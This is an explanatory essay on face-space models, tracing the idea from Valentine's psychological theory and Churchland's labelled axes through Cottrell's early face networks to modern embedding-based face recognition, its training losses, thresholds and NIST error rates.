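# Reading a face-recognition network's hidden layer as a face-space

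## What is a face-space, and what does it mean to read one?

A face-space is a geometric model in which each face is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the two faces are. Psychologists use face-spaces to explain why people remember some faces better than others. Engineers use them in face-recognition systems, which turn each photograph into a list of numbers and compare two photographs by the distance between their lists. The philosopher Paul Churchland brought the idea into philosophy in the 1980s and 1990s as part of a general theory of how brains represent the world.

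Reading a face-space means saying what its positions and axes stand for. A modest reading is that two nearby points come from photographs of the same person, which anyone can test by checking who is in the photographs. A much bolder reading is that the seventh coordinate measures the width of the nose. That needs a different kind of evidence, and much of the evidence people have offered for such readings would support other labels just as well.

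### Units, layers and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of units, small computing elements loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and converts the sum into one output number, its activation. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the photograph, perhaps with one unit for the brightness of each pixel, and the output layer holds the answer, perhaps with one unit for each person in the training set. One or more hidden layers lie between them.

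Training sets the weights, which start out random and give useless answers. The designer presents a photograph whose correct answer is known. An algorithm measures the error, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced it, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many thousands of corrections, the answers are mostly right. The designer specifies the input and the desired output, but nobody decides what a particular hidden unit should respond to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, reviewing Churchland's work for *Nature* in *What Thoughts Are Made Of* (1995), wrote that such networks classify faces by partitioning a space of activations. Each category gets a region, and the centre of the region is the category's prototype.

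A face-space is just another way of describing the hidden layer. If the layer has three units and a photograph produces the activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A layer of five hundred units has a space with five hundred axes, which is impossible to draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The angle between them is the angle between the lines drawn to each from the zero point, where every activation is zero. It depends on the proportions among the activations and not on their overall size. Which face is nearest can depend on which measure is used, so "close together" means little unless the measure is specified. For example, the photograph at (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.6 away from one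 at (0.3, 0.6, 0.6), but the angle between them is zero because they lie in exactly the same direction. It is only 0.14 away from another at (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), but the angle between them is about 27 degrees.

### Valentine's psychological face-space

The psychologist Tim Valentine published the face-space model in 1991 as a theory of human perception and memory that involved no neural network. Valentine, Lewis and Hills (2014) describe the model and its later development in *Face-space*. Each face that a person encodes has a location in a space whose axes are the dimensions people use to tell faces apart. Valentine deliberately left open what these dimensions are and how many there are, but candidates included the height of the head, the distance between the eyes, age and masculinity. The model does assume that faces follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, along every axis, so the average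 face lies at the centre, where faces are densest.

Crowding explains why distinctive faces are easier to recognise. People perceive a face's position in the space with some error, which grows when they see the face briefly or upside down. Typical faces crowd near the centre, where a small error is enough to mistake one person for another. Distinctive faces lie far from the average and have few neighbours, so the right person is probably still the nearest one even after a large error. Valentine therefore predicted that turning faces upside down would impair recognition of distinctive faces less than typical ones. Two experiments with unfamiliar faces confirmed the prediction, and a third found the same pattern with famous people. Earlier, Valentine and Vicki Bruce had found that people recognised distinctive famous faces faster than typical ones, but took longer to decide that a distinctive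 face was a face when the alternatives were faces with jumbled parts.

The same geometry offers an explanation for the other-race effect, people's tendency to be worse at recognising faces from other ethnic groups. Valentine assumed that experience selects and stretches the axes so that they separate the faces a person actually meets. Those axes capture the variation among faces from an unfamiliar group poorly, so these faces form a dense cluster away from the centre. Papesh and Goldinger later found this denser grouping when they reconstructed people's spaces from judgements of Black and White faces. Chiroro and Valentine reported in 1995 that mere exposure did not remove the effect. People improved only where their social surroundings required them to learn many individuals from the other group, and those who had done so became slightly worse with their own, as one would expect if a single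 set of axes has to serve both groups. But people also recognise students of their own university better, although no physical difference separates those faces from the rest. Valentine and colleagues suggest that motivation changes the weight of the axes, which lets the model accommodate this result but makes it harder to refute.

Caricature turned out to be the most instructive case. A program can make one by recording landmarks such as the corners of the eyes on many faces, averaging them, and then exaggerating one person's differences from the average by, say, 30 or 50 per cent. In the example that accompanies *Caricaturing and face-space theory*, a man's long chin grows longer and the small gap between his eyes and eyebrows shrinks further. In the space, the face slides outwards along the line that runs from the average through the original. Several early studies found that people recognised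 caricatures better than accurate pictures, and Valentine's framework offers two explanations:

- In the norm-based version, the mind stores each face as a direction and a distance from the average face. Direction carries identity and distance carries distinctiveness. A caricature keeps the direction and lengthens the line, so it is a stronger signal of the same identity.
- In the exemplar-based version, the average has no special role and the mind stores only individual points. A caricature moves away from the stored face it should match, but it also moves away from that face's competitors, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

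Michael Lewis built the exemplar version as a computer model, obtained the caricature advantage from it, and estimated from the caricature data that people use between 15 and 22 dimensions. So the advantage cannot tell the two versions apart. Philosophers call an interpretation underdetermined when the evidence fits at least one rival equally well, and the role of the average face was underdetermined by the caricature experiments in just this sense. (The advantage itself has since come into doubt. It showed up mostly with line drawings or very brief presentations, and more recent studies found no benefit or even a benefit for faces shifted towards the average.)

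After staring for a while at an "anti-face", the point on the opposite side of the average from some individual, people need less of that individual's features to identify the person. In a 2001 experiment the threshold fell by 12.5 per cent. Modellers have reproduced such after-effects with exemplars too, so they are not clear evidence for a norm. A 2010 experiment by Ross, Hancock and Lewis was a better test. They altered faces by the same physical amount, either along the line from the average or at a slant to it, and people found the changes along the line harder to notice. If similarity were simply the distance between points, the direction of the change should have made no difference. The result counts against the simplest exemplar model, though Valentine and colleagues still regard the role of the norm as an open question.

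Flat pictures of a face-space can mislead because they show most faces close to the average. Burton and Vokey pointed out in 1998 that few faces are close to it when there are many axes, because hardly anyone is average on all of them at once. If 1,000 faces vary normally on 1,000 independent axes, nearly all of them lie about 32 standard deviations from the centre (the square root of 1,000; Valentine and colleagues give the figure as 1,000, which is the squared distance). The density of faces is still greatest at the centre, so the predictions about distinctiveness hold.

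### Churchland's labelled axes

In a 1986 article, Churchland proposed that the brain codes faces as points in a space, much as it codes tastes. Leitl (1997) copied the article's closing sections to a mailing list in *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*. The tongue has receptors for sweet, sour, salty and bitter, so any taste is a point in a four-dimensional space, and tastes that seem alike lie close together. The space for faces would have perhaps twenty dimensions, each for a salient feature such as nose length or facial width. Even if the brain could distinguish only five positions on each dimension, the space would contain 5^20 positions, or about 95 trillion. Photographs of Einstein as a young man and as an old man would look alike because they occupy nearby positions.

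Researchers can name the axes for taste by applying sugar or salt and seeing which receptors respond. Churchland had no such list of receptors for faces. His suggestion that an axis might code nose length was reasonable, but he presented it as no more than plausible.

Churchland popularized the idea with a drawing in his 1995 book *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*. It shows faces placed in a box with three axes, each standing for a property such as the width of the nose. Churchland chose three axes for ease of drawing. He called the number "highly unrealistic" and guessed that the human space has at least twenty. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, part of a long dispute with Churchland about meaning, Fodor and Lepore (1999) explain that a face's position along an axis represents the face as having that property to that degree. They also show that what closeness in the box means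 depends on how the axes are labeled. If the nose-width axis stood for the body weight of the face's owner instead, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike.

Churchland did not always label his axes this way. A diagram that Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) adapted from his 1989 work in *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* has axes marked only "dimension 1" to "dimension 3", with two prototypes on either side of a dividing surface. Another figure in the 1995 book has axes named after neurons. The pictures look similar, but a neuron's name identifies which cell to measure, while "nose width" describes what the measurement is supposed to mean. Fodor and Lepore accused Churchland of sliding from one kind of axis to the other without an argument. He kept the general picture in later work. According to a review of his book *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a population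 of neurons comes to represent the dimensions along which faces differ, and a known face excites a particular region of the resulting space.

### Three spaces under one name

"Face-space" now refers to a psychological model, a network's activation space or a space with named axes, and writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Researchers fit the psychological model to people's behaviour, usually with multidimensional scaling, as *Leveraging Computer Vision Face Representation to Understand Human Face Representation* explains. People judge how similar pairs of faces are, and a program arranges points so that the distances between them match the judgements as closely as possible. The judgements determine the arrangement, but any interpretation of the axes is a further hypothesis. The caption to *Caricaturing and face-space theory* still describes the coded dimensions as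 unknown.

An activation space needs no human judgements. *Social and sexual consequences of facial femininity in a non-human primate* measured the femininity of human and mandrill faces using VGGFace, a network already trained to recognise more than two thousand celebrities from 2.6 million images. The researchers retrained the network on more faces and used its penultimate layer as the face space. Each axis is clearly defined as the activation of one unit, which anyone with the network can record, but its meaning is less clear because training determined it.

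In a semantic space, the axes stand for properties of the faces themselves. Churchland's box is one example, and the set of cartoon faces that the neuroscientist Doris Tsao describes in Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces* is another. Tsao built the faces from 19 features, including the distance between the eyes and the height of the mouth. She chose these features before drawing any faces, so the meaning of each axis is already known.

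Distances in these different spaces can agree quite well even though the spaces have different axes. *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* reports an experiment in which people judged how different pairs of realistic computer-generated faces looked. Distances in a statistical model of how real faces vary predicted these judgements as well as the best neural networks did. The statistical model's axes come from principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, while a network's axes are its units. If both predict the judgements equally well, the judgements give no reason to think people use one set of axes rather than the other, or to label any axis "nose width".

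The question is when someone may apply the named axes of a semantic space to the activation space of a trained network. Suppose a hidden unit responds strongly to photographs of people with wide noses. Labelling it "nose width" would be premature if those photographs also differed from the rest in age, sex or camera angle, because the unit might be responding to any of these. Even a perfect match would not explain why this unit's axis deserves a name more than a direction that mixes the activations of many units. Churchland could not settle these points with his drawing, but he could appeal to small, real networks that Garrison Cottrell and colleagues had trained on photographs of faces by 1990, whose hidden units could be inspected.

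## What did the first face networks hold in their hidden layers?

The face networks that Churchland drew on first learned to copy photographs, and a second, much smaller network then learned to name the faces. Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had worked on image compression, or storing a picture in fewer numbers than it has pixels, before he turned to faces. In *Learning Internal Representations from Gray-Scale Images*, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) trained a network to reproduce its input and found that it compressed pictures almost as efficiently as the best existing engineering methods. Cottrell and his colleagues then asked whether numbers that are enough to redraw a face are also enough to identify whose it is.

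### Compression without labels

A compression network (now called an autoencoder) has one output unit for every input unit and far fewer hidden units between them. The target for each output unit is the brightness of the matching input pixel. If x_i is the brightness of pixel i and y_i is the output for that pixel, training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of (y_i − x_i)^2 over all pixels and photographs, without using the names or sexes of the people shown.

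Everything that reaches the output layer passes through the hidden layer, so a few dozen activations must carry enough information to redraw thousands of pixels. This works only because photographs of faces are so repetitive. If the eyes are in the same place in every picture, a dark pixel at the left eye nearly always goes with a dark pixel at the right eye, so one number can represent both.

After training, the researchers run each photograph through the network again and record its hidden activations, which define a point in activation space. To read labels from these points, they train a separate network with no hidden units. Its "female" unit, for instance, gives a high output if the weighted sum of the activations is large. All the points with the same sum lie on a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The unit can therefore succeed only if some flat surface has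 the women's photographs on one side and the men's on the other.

### Eleven people and thirteen other pictures

Fleming and Cottrell (1990), in *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction*, applied this method to 64 photographs of 11 people and to 13 images without faces. A one-layer network learned from the hidden activations to distinguish faces from other things and to label each face by name and sex.

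Philosophers mostly know the results from Churchland's retelling, which Townsend (2023) sets out in detail in *Representation in Neural Networks*. The photographs were 64 by 64 pixels, so the network had 4,096 input units. It had eight output units: one for "face", one for "male", one for "female", and five that together gave an arbitrary binary number as the person's name. The network labelled all its training images correctly and named the right person in 98 per cent of new photographs of the same eleven people. With new scenes and strangers, it separated faces from non-faces without error and got the strangers' sex right about 80 per cent of the time.

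The scores on new photographs matter most, because a network can get its training images right by memorising them. Unsurprisingly, the hardest test was telling the sex of strangers, since a readout unit trained on only eleven people has little chance to separate the signs of sex from incidental features such as one man's haircut.

Fleming and Cottrell also found that the network's answers stayed accurate over a considerable range of partial or shifted photographs. Compression probably helps with the partial ones. The output layer can produce only mixtures of the patterns it has learned, so a face with a strip missing tends to give activations close to those of some complete face.

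Accounts of this network disagree about the size of its hidden layer. Townsend gives 256 units in one place and 80 in another. Fleming and Cottrell's abstract gives no number, but Churchland writes in a caption in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007) that the space has 80 dimensions, one for each unit. Eighty is the better figure, because Townsend was summarising Churchland's account. The 256 may be a slip, since an ordinary grey-scale image has 256 levels of brightness. With 80 units, the network has to compress the image to one activation for about every 51 pixels.

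### Twenty students, eight emotions

Cottrell and Metcalfe (1990), in *EMPATH*, used a larger and more uniform set of photographs. Ten women and ten men, all psychology students, each posed for eight pictures while feigning eight emotions, including astonishment, delight, misery and anger. Cottrell and Metcalfe aligned the resulting 160 images by the eyes and mouth, following Francis Galton's 1878 procedure for composite portraits. They reduced each image to 4,096 pixels. They also gave all the images the same average brightness and variance, so a network could not recognise someone merely because that person's photographs were darker.

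The compression network had 40 hidden units, about one for every hundred pixels, and reproduced the training photographs with an error of about 12 grey levels per pixel. A one-layer network then took the 40 activations as input. It identified the person correctly in 99 per cent of the photographs, misidentifying one picture of a woman as another woman, and identified the sex correctly in all of them.

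Emotion was harder to read out, and although giving this readout network 20 hidden units helped, further training improved performance on some emotions at the expense of others. Performance was weaker on 40 photographs of five new people and worsened with training, which suggests that the readout was fitting peculiarities of the original twenty people. The photographs were part of the problem, because the students were good at looking astonished or delighted but poor at looking bored, sleepy or miserable, whatever they believed they were expressing. Ten people who judged a quarter of the pictures also confused neighbouring emotions, for example by accepting many "pleased" faces as good examples of "delighted". The networks made some mistakes that people did not, such as accepting "angry" as a description of delighted faces. Cottrell and Metcalfe suspected that they had caused these mistakes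 by setting the threshold for a "yes" low enough that the networks accepted labels as often as people did.

The 80 per cent score for sex that Churchland reports for strangers is better evidence that a hidden layer arranges faces partly by sex than the 100 per cent in EMPATH. In a space of 40 dimensions, a flat surface can divide 20 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to be specially aligned. The same is true of the 20 students' clusters if each student's eight photographs lie close together. A readout unit could then learn to separate students born in odd months from those born in even months perfectly, although no photograph shows a birthday. On photographs of strangers, that unit would do no better than chance.

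### White noise in the units, faces in the components

Cottrell and Metcalfe then looked at what the 40 hidden units responded to. Each unit has 4,096 incoming weights, one per pixel, which can be displayed as a picture of the unit's receptive field. Bright spots show where a bright pixel raises the unit's activation, and dark spots show where it lowers it. The receptive fields in EMPATH looked like white noise. A unit that measured the width of the nose would probably have had bright and dark patches around the nostrils.

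Face-like patterns appeared only after Cottrell and Metcalfe applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run all 160 photographs through the network and record the 40 activations for each.
2. For every pair of units, calculate the covariance: how far each activation is from its own average, multiplied together and averaged over the photographs. The covariance is positive if the two units tend to rise and fall together. The results fill a table C with 40 rows and 40 columns.
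3. Find the principal components, the perpendicular directions ranked by variance. Each is a list v of 40 numbers for which Cv = λv, where λ is the variance of the points along that direction.
4. Feed each direction through the output layer of the compression network, which turns it into a picture.

Suppose, for example, that two units each have a variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.8. The first principal component is the diagonal along which both activations rise equally, and the variance along it is 1.8. The second is the opposite diagonal, along which one activation rises as the other falls, and the variance along it is 0.2. The first component therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance, although it does not align with either unit's axis.

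Something similar happened in EMPATH with 40 units. The hidden layer held enough information to identify nearly everyone, but a person inspecting the units one at a time would have found nothing to label. Cottrell and Metcalfe could see faces only after they switched to the principal components, which are axes chosen by how much variance they capture. No part of the network computes these components separately, and a component may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

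Individual units do not always look like noise. Cottrell and Metcalfe mention that face-like units had developed in the earlier work with Fleming at some learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each correction shifts the weights. Churchland's book shows pictures of the input that would most excite given units in the earlier network, and each picture involves the whole face. The two networks also differed in their photographs and number of hidden units, so the comparison is not controlled. But researchers choose the learning rate to make training run well, and it has nothing to do with faces. If it can determine whether a unit looks like a face or like static, then a unit's appearance is poor evidence of what the whole network has learned.

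### Eigenfaces and holons

PCA can produce similar pictures without a network. Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby showed in 1987 that PCA on the pixels of face photographs yields a small set of standard pictures from which one can rebuild the originals. Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland built a recognition system on this idea in 1991, and the standard pictures became known as eigenfaces.

The method treats each photograph as a list of pixel values and subtracts the average face from it. The principal components of what remains have one value per pixel, so each component is itself a picture. Any face is then approximately

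face = average + w1·e1 + w2·e2 + … + wk·ek

where e1 to ek are the eigenfaces and the weights w1 to wk say how much of each to add. To find a weight, one multiplies the face's difference from the average by the eigenface, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The weights are the face's coordinates in a face-space with k axes.

For pictures of 4,096 pixels, the covariance table has nearly 17 million entries, which was too much for the computers of the time. Turk and Pentland instead used a smaller table that compares the photographs with one another. For 160 photographs, it has 160 rows and columns, which is enough because the photographs can differ from their average in at most 159 independent directions. Let A be a table with one photograph per column, after subtracting the average, and A' the same table with rows and columns exchanged. If A'Av = λv, multiplying both sides by A gives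 AA'(Av) = λ(Av). AA' is the large pixel table, apart from a constant factor, so Av is one of its principal components and hence an eigenface.

The directions in which photographs vary most need not be the ones that distinguish people. The first few eigenfaces often capture mainly the lighting, so leaving them out can improve recognition. Turk and Pentland's system averaged 96 per cent accuracy when the lighting changed, 85 per cent when the orientation of the head changed, and 64 per cent when the size of the face changed. Bartlett, Movellan and Sejnowski point out in *Face Modeling by Information Maximization* that PCA also uses only the relations between pairs of pixels, while much of what matters for recognition may lie in relations among many pixels at once.

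Eigenfaces explain the noise in EMPATH's units rather well. Cottrell and Paul Munro had already found in 1988 that the hidden units of a compression network span almost the same subspace as the leading principal components of the images, so 40 hidden units can redraw roughly the same range of pictures as the first 40 eigenfaces. Copying images accurately requires that range but not particular axes within it, so each unit can be a mix of many eigenfaces. PCA on the activations undoes the mixing, and Cottrell and Metcalfe noted that their components resembled Turk and Pentland's eigenfaces.

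Cottrell and Metcalfe called these components holons. They defined a holon as an element of a representation whose receptive field covers the whole object. Ideally, the holons should also share the information as evenly as possible, which makes the representation resistant to noise and rules out "grandmother cells", units that each respond to one particular person. They conceded that "whole object" is hard to define. They thought a room, for example, could not have holons because nobody can take in all of it at once.

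The definition is broad enough to include a principal component of the activations, or a hidden unit whose receptive field looks like noise, provided that the noise extends over the whole face. It excludes a unit that responds only to the nose. Calling something a holon therefore tells us how much of the picture it depends on, but not what, if anything, it stands for. Cottrell and Metcalfe contrasted their features with those of earlier recognition systems, such as one that Takeo Kanade described in 1973, which relied on distances between parts of the face. The nose-width axis in Churchland's drawing would have suited Kanade's system, but nothing like it turned up in EMPATH.

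### Churchland's partitions

Churchland also described the space without naming its axes. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, he describes a network trained to tell faces from non-faces, men from women, and a handful of named people from one another. Its activation space has a region for faces and a region for everything else. A boundary divides the face region into male and female parts, and each part contains a "hot spot" for every person of that sex whom the network can recognise. In Townsend's summary of the earlier book, the average of the points in each part is the prototype for that sex, and a point halfway between the two prototypes represents a face of ambiguous sex.

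This is a more modest reading than the labelled axes, and the evidence for it is better. If there is a region for each person, new photographs of that person should fall inside it, and 98 per cent of them did. The results for strangers suggest that the boundary between the sexes is blurrier. But the nesting of the regions comes more from the labels than from the network. In a one-layer readout, the "face" unit and the "female" unit each divide the entire space with a flat surface, and neither depends on the other. The male and female regions lie inside the face region because we only ask about sex when a picture contains a face.

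Churchland also writes that training on these categories partitioned the space. But by Fleming and Cottrell's account, they trained the hidden layer to copy images and used the labels to train only the one-layer network that read its activations. Cottrell and Metcalfe likewise stress that their network had not learned its features for recognition. If the labels had trained the hidden layer, every mistake about a name or a sex would have led to corrections in the hidden units' weights, which would tend to pull photographs of the same person together. Instead, in both cases the labels determined only where the boundaries went among points already in place, so any clustering by person or sex was there before anyone supplied the labels.

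That makes the clusters more interesting, but they still depended partly on human choices. Fleming and Cottrell used 64 faces and 13 other pictures, so faces accounted for most of the error that training had to reduce. Cottrell and Metcalfe lined up everyone's eyes and mouth, so two photographs of the same student must have matched closely in the hairline and the outline of the head. A network that only copies pixels will put such similar photographs near each other, even if they show two strangers with similar hair under the same lamp.

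Cottrell later built networks in which labels did train a hidden layer. *What can computational models tell us about face processing?* describes a series of these models, in which PCA, calculated directly, does the compression instead. One experiment used 300 pictures of faces, books, cups, cans and Greebles (made-up objects that psychologists use to study how people become experts). Some networks learned only to tell the kinds of object apart, while others also learned to tell individuals of one kind apart, such as Bob from Ted. Cottrell then applied PCA to the hidden activations and plotted the first two components. Learning individuals had magnified the small differences within a kind, which matter less for telling kinds apart. Even before training on Greebles, the networks that had learned individuals spread them further apart, and they then learned the Greebles' names faster.

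## How does a network recognise a face by its nearest neighbour?

The early networks could name only people who had appeared in their training. To add a name, a researcher had to assign it to the output units and retrain them. Current systems have no output units for names. The network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the photograph's position in a face-space. To recognise someone, an ordinary program finds the nearest stored embedding and checks that it is close enough.

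### The matching procedure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition systems from around the world. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the agency, outlines the steps these systems share, and McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, give the arithmetic for ten publicly available networks. A typical search runs as follows:

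1. Find the face and align it, by shifting, turning and resizing the picture until the eyes and mouth are in standard positions.
2. Run the aligned picture through the network and record the activations of the last layer. These are the embedding, often 512 numbers.
3. Scale the embedding to length one, by dividing each number by the square root of the sum of all the squared numbers.
4. Compare the result, called the probe, with every embedding in the gallery, the stored embeddings of known people.
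5. Take the closest one. Accept it if it lies within a chosen threshold, and otherwise report no match.

Scaling each embedding to length 1 removes the conflict between distance and angle. For example, (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) both become (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). All embeddings then lie on a sphere around the zero point, so they can differ only in direction.

Suppose the last layer has two units, so the sphere is a circle. The gallery holds three people, at A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, −0.8), and the probe is P = (0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between two points of length one is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For P and A, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. The squared distance between them is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.4.

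| Person | Angle from P | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.9° | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 53.1° | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 90° | 0 | 2 |

Cosine and distance always agree about who is nearest, because multiplying out the squared distance gives

|P − A|² = |P|² + |A|² − 2(P·A) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2 − 2 cos θ

where P·A is the sum of the products and θ is the angle. A larger cosine therefore always means a smaller distance. (Turning the whole circle would change every coordinate but none of the angles or distances.)

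Let the threshold be a squared distance of 0.5, which is the same as a cosine of 0.75. A is nearest, at 0.4, which is within the threshold, so the program accepts A. If A were missing from the gallery, B would be nearest, at 0.8, and the program would report no match. Without a threshold, the program would name B, and it would give every stranger the name of someone in the gallery.

### Verification, identification and the threshold

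The example is identification, or one-to-many matching, which compares a probe with everyone in a gallery. Verification, or one-to-one matching, tests whether someone is the person they claim to be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the example of a border check that compares a live picture of a traveller with the passport photograph. If P's owner claimed to be B, the program would calculate only the squared distance to B, 0.8, and reject the claim without calculating the smaller distance to A.

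The system's operator sets the threshold. A stricter threshold prevents some false matches but misses more true ones. Investigators may use no threshold and look through the top of the list instead. In Grother's illustration, a search returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, where a higher score means a closer match. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first candidate, since the second scores 2.998, while an investigator using no threshold would look at all eight. Searching without a threshold is risky because it returns a top candidate even when the culprit is not in the gallery.

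A raw score means little unless we know how often photographs of two different people reach it. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several systems. A 2025 system gave a score of 0.4118, which fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. A 2014 system gave a higher score, 0.562, but about one in 500 such pairs would reach it, so Grother counts it as a failed match.

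A badly chosen threshold can make a good embedding look useless. The Federation of American Scientists recounts a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's Rekognition system, at its default threshold of 80 per cent, matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 per cent for law enforcement, and the ACLU answered that a default that produces such errors is dangerous.

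### Nearest photograph or nearest prototype

A gallery often contains several photographs of the same person. The program can keep each photograph's embedding and look for the nearest one, or it can combine each person's embeddings into a prototype and look for the nearest prototype. McNeely-White and colleagues build prototypes by averaging the embeddings of frames from the same video, adding the result to the embeddings of the person's other pictures, and scaling the sum back to length one. Averaging the frames first prevents a long video from outweighing a few still photographs.

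The nearest photograph and the nearest prototype, the average of a person's photographs, can belong to different people. Suppose Dana has photographs at 0° and 60° on the circle, Eve has one at 95°, and the probe lies at 75°. The nearest photograph is Dana's, 15° away. But Dana's prototype lies at 30°, which is 45° from the probe, while Eve's is 20° away, so the nearest prototype is Eve's. Averaging helps when a person's photographs scatter around a centre because of incidental differences such as lighting, which partly cancel out. If the photographs instead form separate clumps, such as frontal views and profiles, averaging can make recognition worse, because the prototype may fall between the clumps, where there are no photographs.

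### Why the method works for people absent from training

The matching procedure doesn't use the identities of the people in the training set, so a system can enrol a new person by storing the point for one photograph, without changing the network's weights. This works only if the network puts photographs of an unfamiliar person close together and away from everyone else's, which has to be tested experimentally.

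A network trained to group photographs of many thousands of people by person must respond to differences that persist when the lighting, expression and camera angle change. Those differences will usually separate strangers too, because strangers' faces differ in much the same ways. Training on only five people would not require such general features, since a beard and a pair of glasses could be enough to tell them apart.

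McNeely-White and colleagues tested their ten networks on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of about 3,500 people, none of whom had appeared in the training data. One network had been trained on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. It recognised 96.3 per cent of the pairs showing the same person at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000, and 89.8 per cent at one in a million. The pictures were unconstrained and the networks are now several years old, but the results show that the space extends to new people.

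The same tests suggest that having varied photographs of each person matters a good deal. Two of the networks had the same design and loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), but one was trained on half a million photographs of 10,500 people and the other on 3.3 million photographs of 9,100 people. With one false match in 10,000 allowed, the first recognised 69.7 per cent of true pairs and the second 80.8 per cent, although the second was trained on fewer people. The collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

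### How training shapes the space

Modern networks use labels to move the points themselves, whereas the compression networks of 1990 used them only to draw boundaries among points already in place. Early deep networks, such as DeepFace in 2014, moved the points indirectly. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (Kansy, Raël and colleagues, 2023) explains that these networks treated recognition as a choice among the people in the training set. Such training rewards putting each photograph on the correct side of a boundary, but it does not directly reward small distances between photographs of the same person and large distances between those of different people, which nearest-neighbour matching depends on.

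FaceNet, which Florian Schroff and colleagues at Google published in 2015, trained on the distances themselves. It takes three photographs at a time: x and y show the same person, and z shows someone else. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings of length one, the triplet loss is

L = max(0, d(x, y) − d(x, z) + α)

The number α is a margin, which FaceNet set to 0.2. The loss is zero only if the stranger's photograph z is farther from x than the matching photograph y is, by at least that margin. Otherwise, training shifts the weights to bring x and y closer together and push x and z apart.

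With P as x in the earlier example, if P is a photograph of A and B is the stranger, the loss is max(0, 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.2) = 0, so this triplet does not change the weights. If P is a photograph of B and A is the stranger, the loss is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The loss for most triplets soon reaches zero, so FaceNet's designers had to look for difficult ones, and the number of possible triplets grows roughly with the cube of the number of photographs.

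ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019, avoids the search for triplets by giving each person in the training set a direction on the sphere. Training adjusts these directions along with the network. Let θ_j be the angle between an embedding and person j's direction, and let k be the person who is actually in the photograph. The loss is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_k + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θ_k + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j)) ]

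where the sum runs over everyone except k. The fraction is close to one, and the loss close to zero, when the embedding is much nearer to k's direction than to anyone else's. The scale s, typically 64, makes the loss react sharply to small differences. The margin m, typically 0.5 radians or about 29°, makes the task artificially harder, because the photograph must be nearest to the right person even after the formula adds 29° to that angle.

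Suppose A, B and C are now the directions of three training people and P is a photograph of A. Without the margin, P is closest to A and the loss is about 0.000003, so training would leave P where it is. With the margin, the angle to A counts as about 65.5° instead of 36.9°, so A now counts as further away than B, which is at 53.1°. The loss rises to about 11.9, and training pulls P towards A. This produces tighter clusters with wider gaps between them, which later leave room for people who weren't in the training set. After training, the system discards the training people's directions and keeps only the network.

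A later method, AdaFace (2022), varies the margin with the quality of the photograph, so that the network does not learn noise from faces too blurred to recognise. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before scaling.

The workings of today's leading commercial systems are largely secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, companies overtook academic groups as the field grew, and they disclose little about their methods or training data. Grother's 2026 diagram still shows an embedding, a comparison score and a threshold, but marks the steps that produce them as intellectual property. A margin loss is a reasonable guess for many systems, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

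### Current error rates

NIST measures two kinds of error. In verification, the false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that a system accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. Moving the threshold can make either rate as small as desired, so a false non-match rate is informative only alongside a false match rate.

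Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* lists NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology sells one of the systems tested, but the best figure in each row below is a competitor's. The list includes one system from each of 451 developers, though not all systems have results for every kind of photograph.

| Photographs compared | False matches allowed | Misses, best system | Misses, median system |
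|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles differing by 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

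The best systems miss about one pair of mugshots in 500, and a gap of twelve years makes almost no difference to them. Kiosk pictures are much harder. People take them without an operator, often with the camera looking down on them and sometimes with part of the face outside the frame, and even the best system misses one pair in 30. (The Federation of American Scientists also gives one in 500 for mugshots in March 2026, but with one false match in a million. Neurotechnology's figure of one in 100,000 is probably the right setting.)

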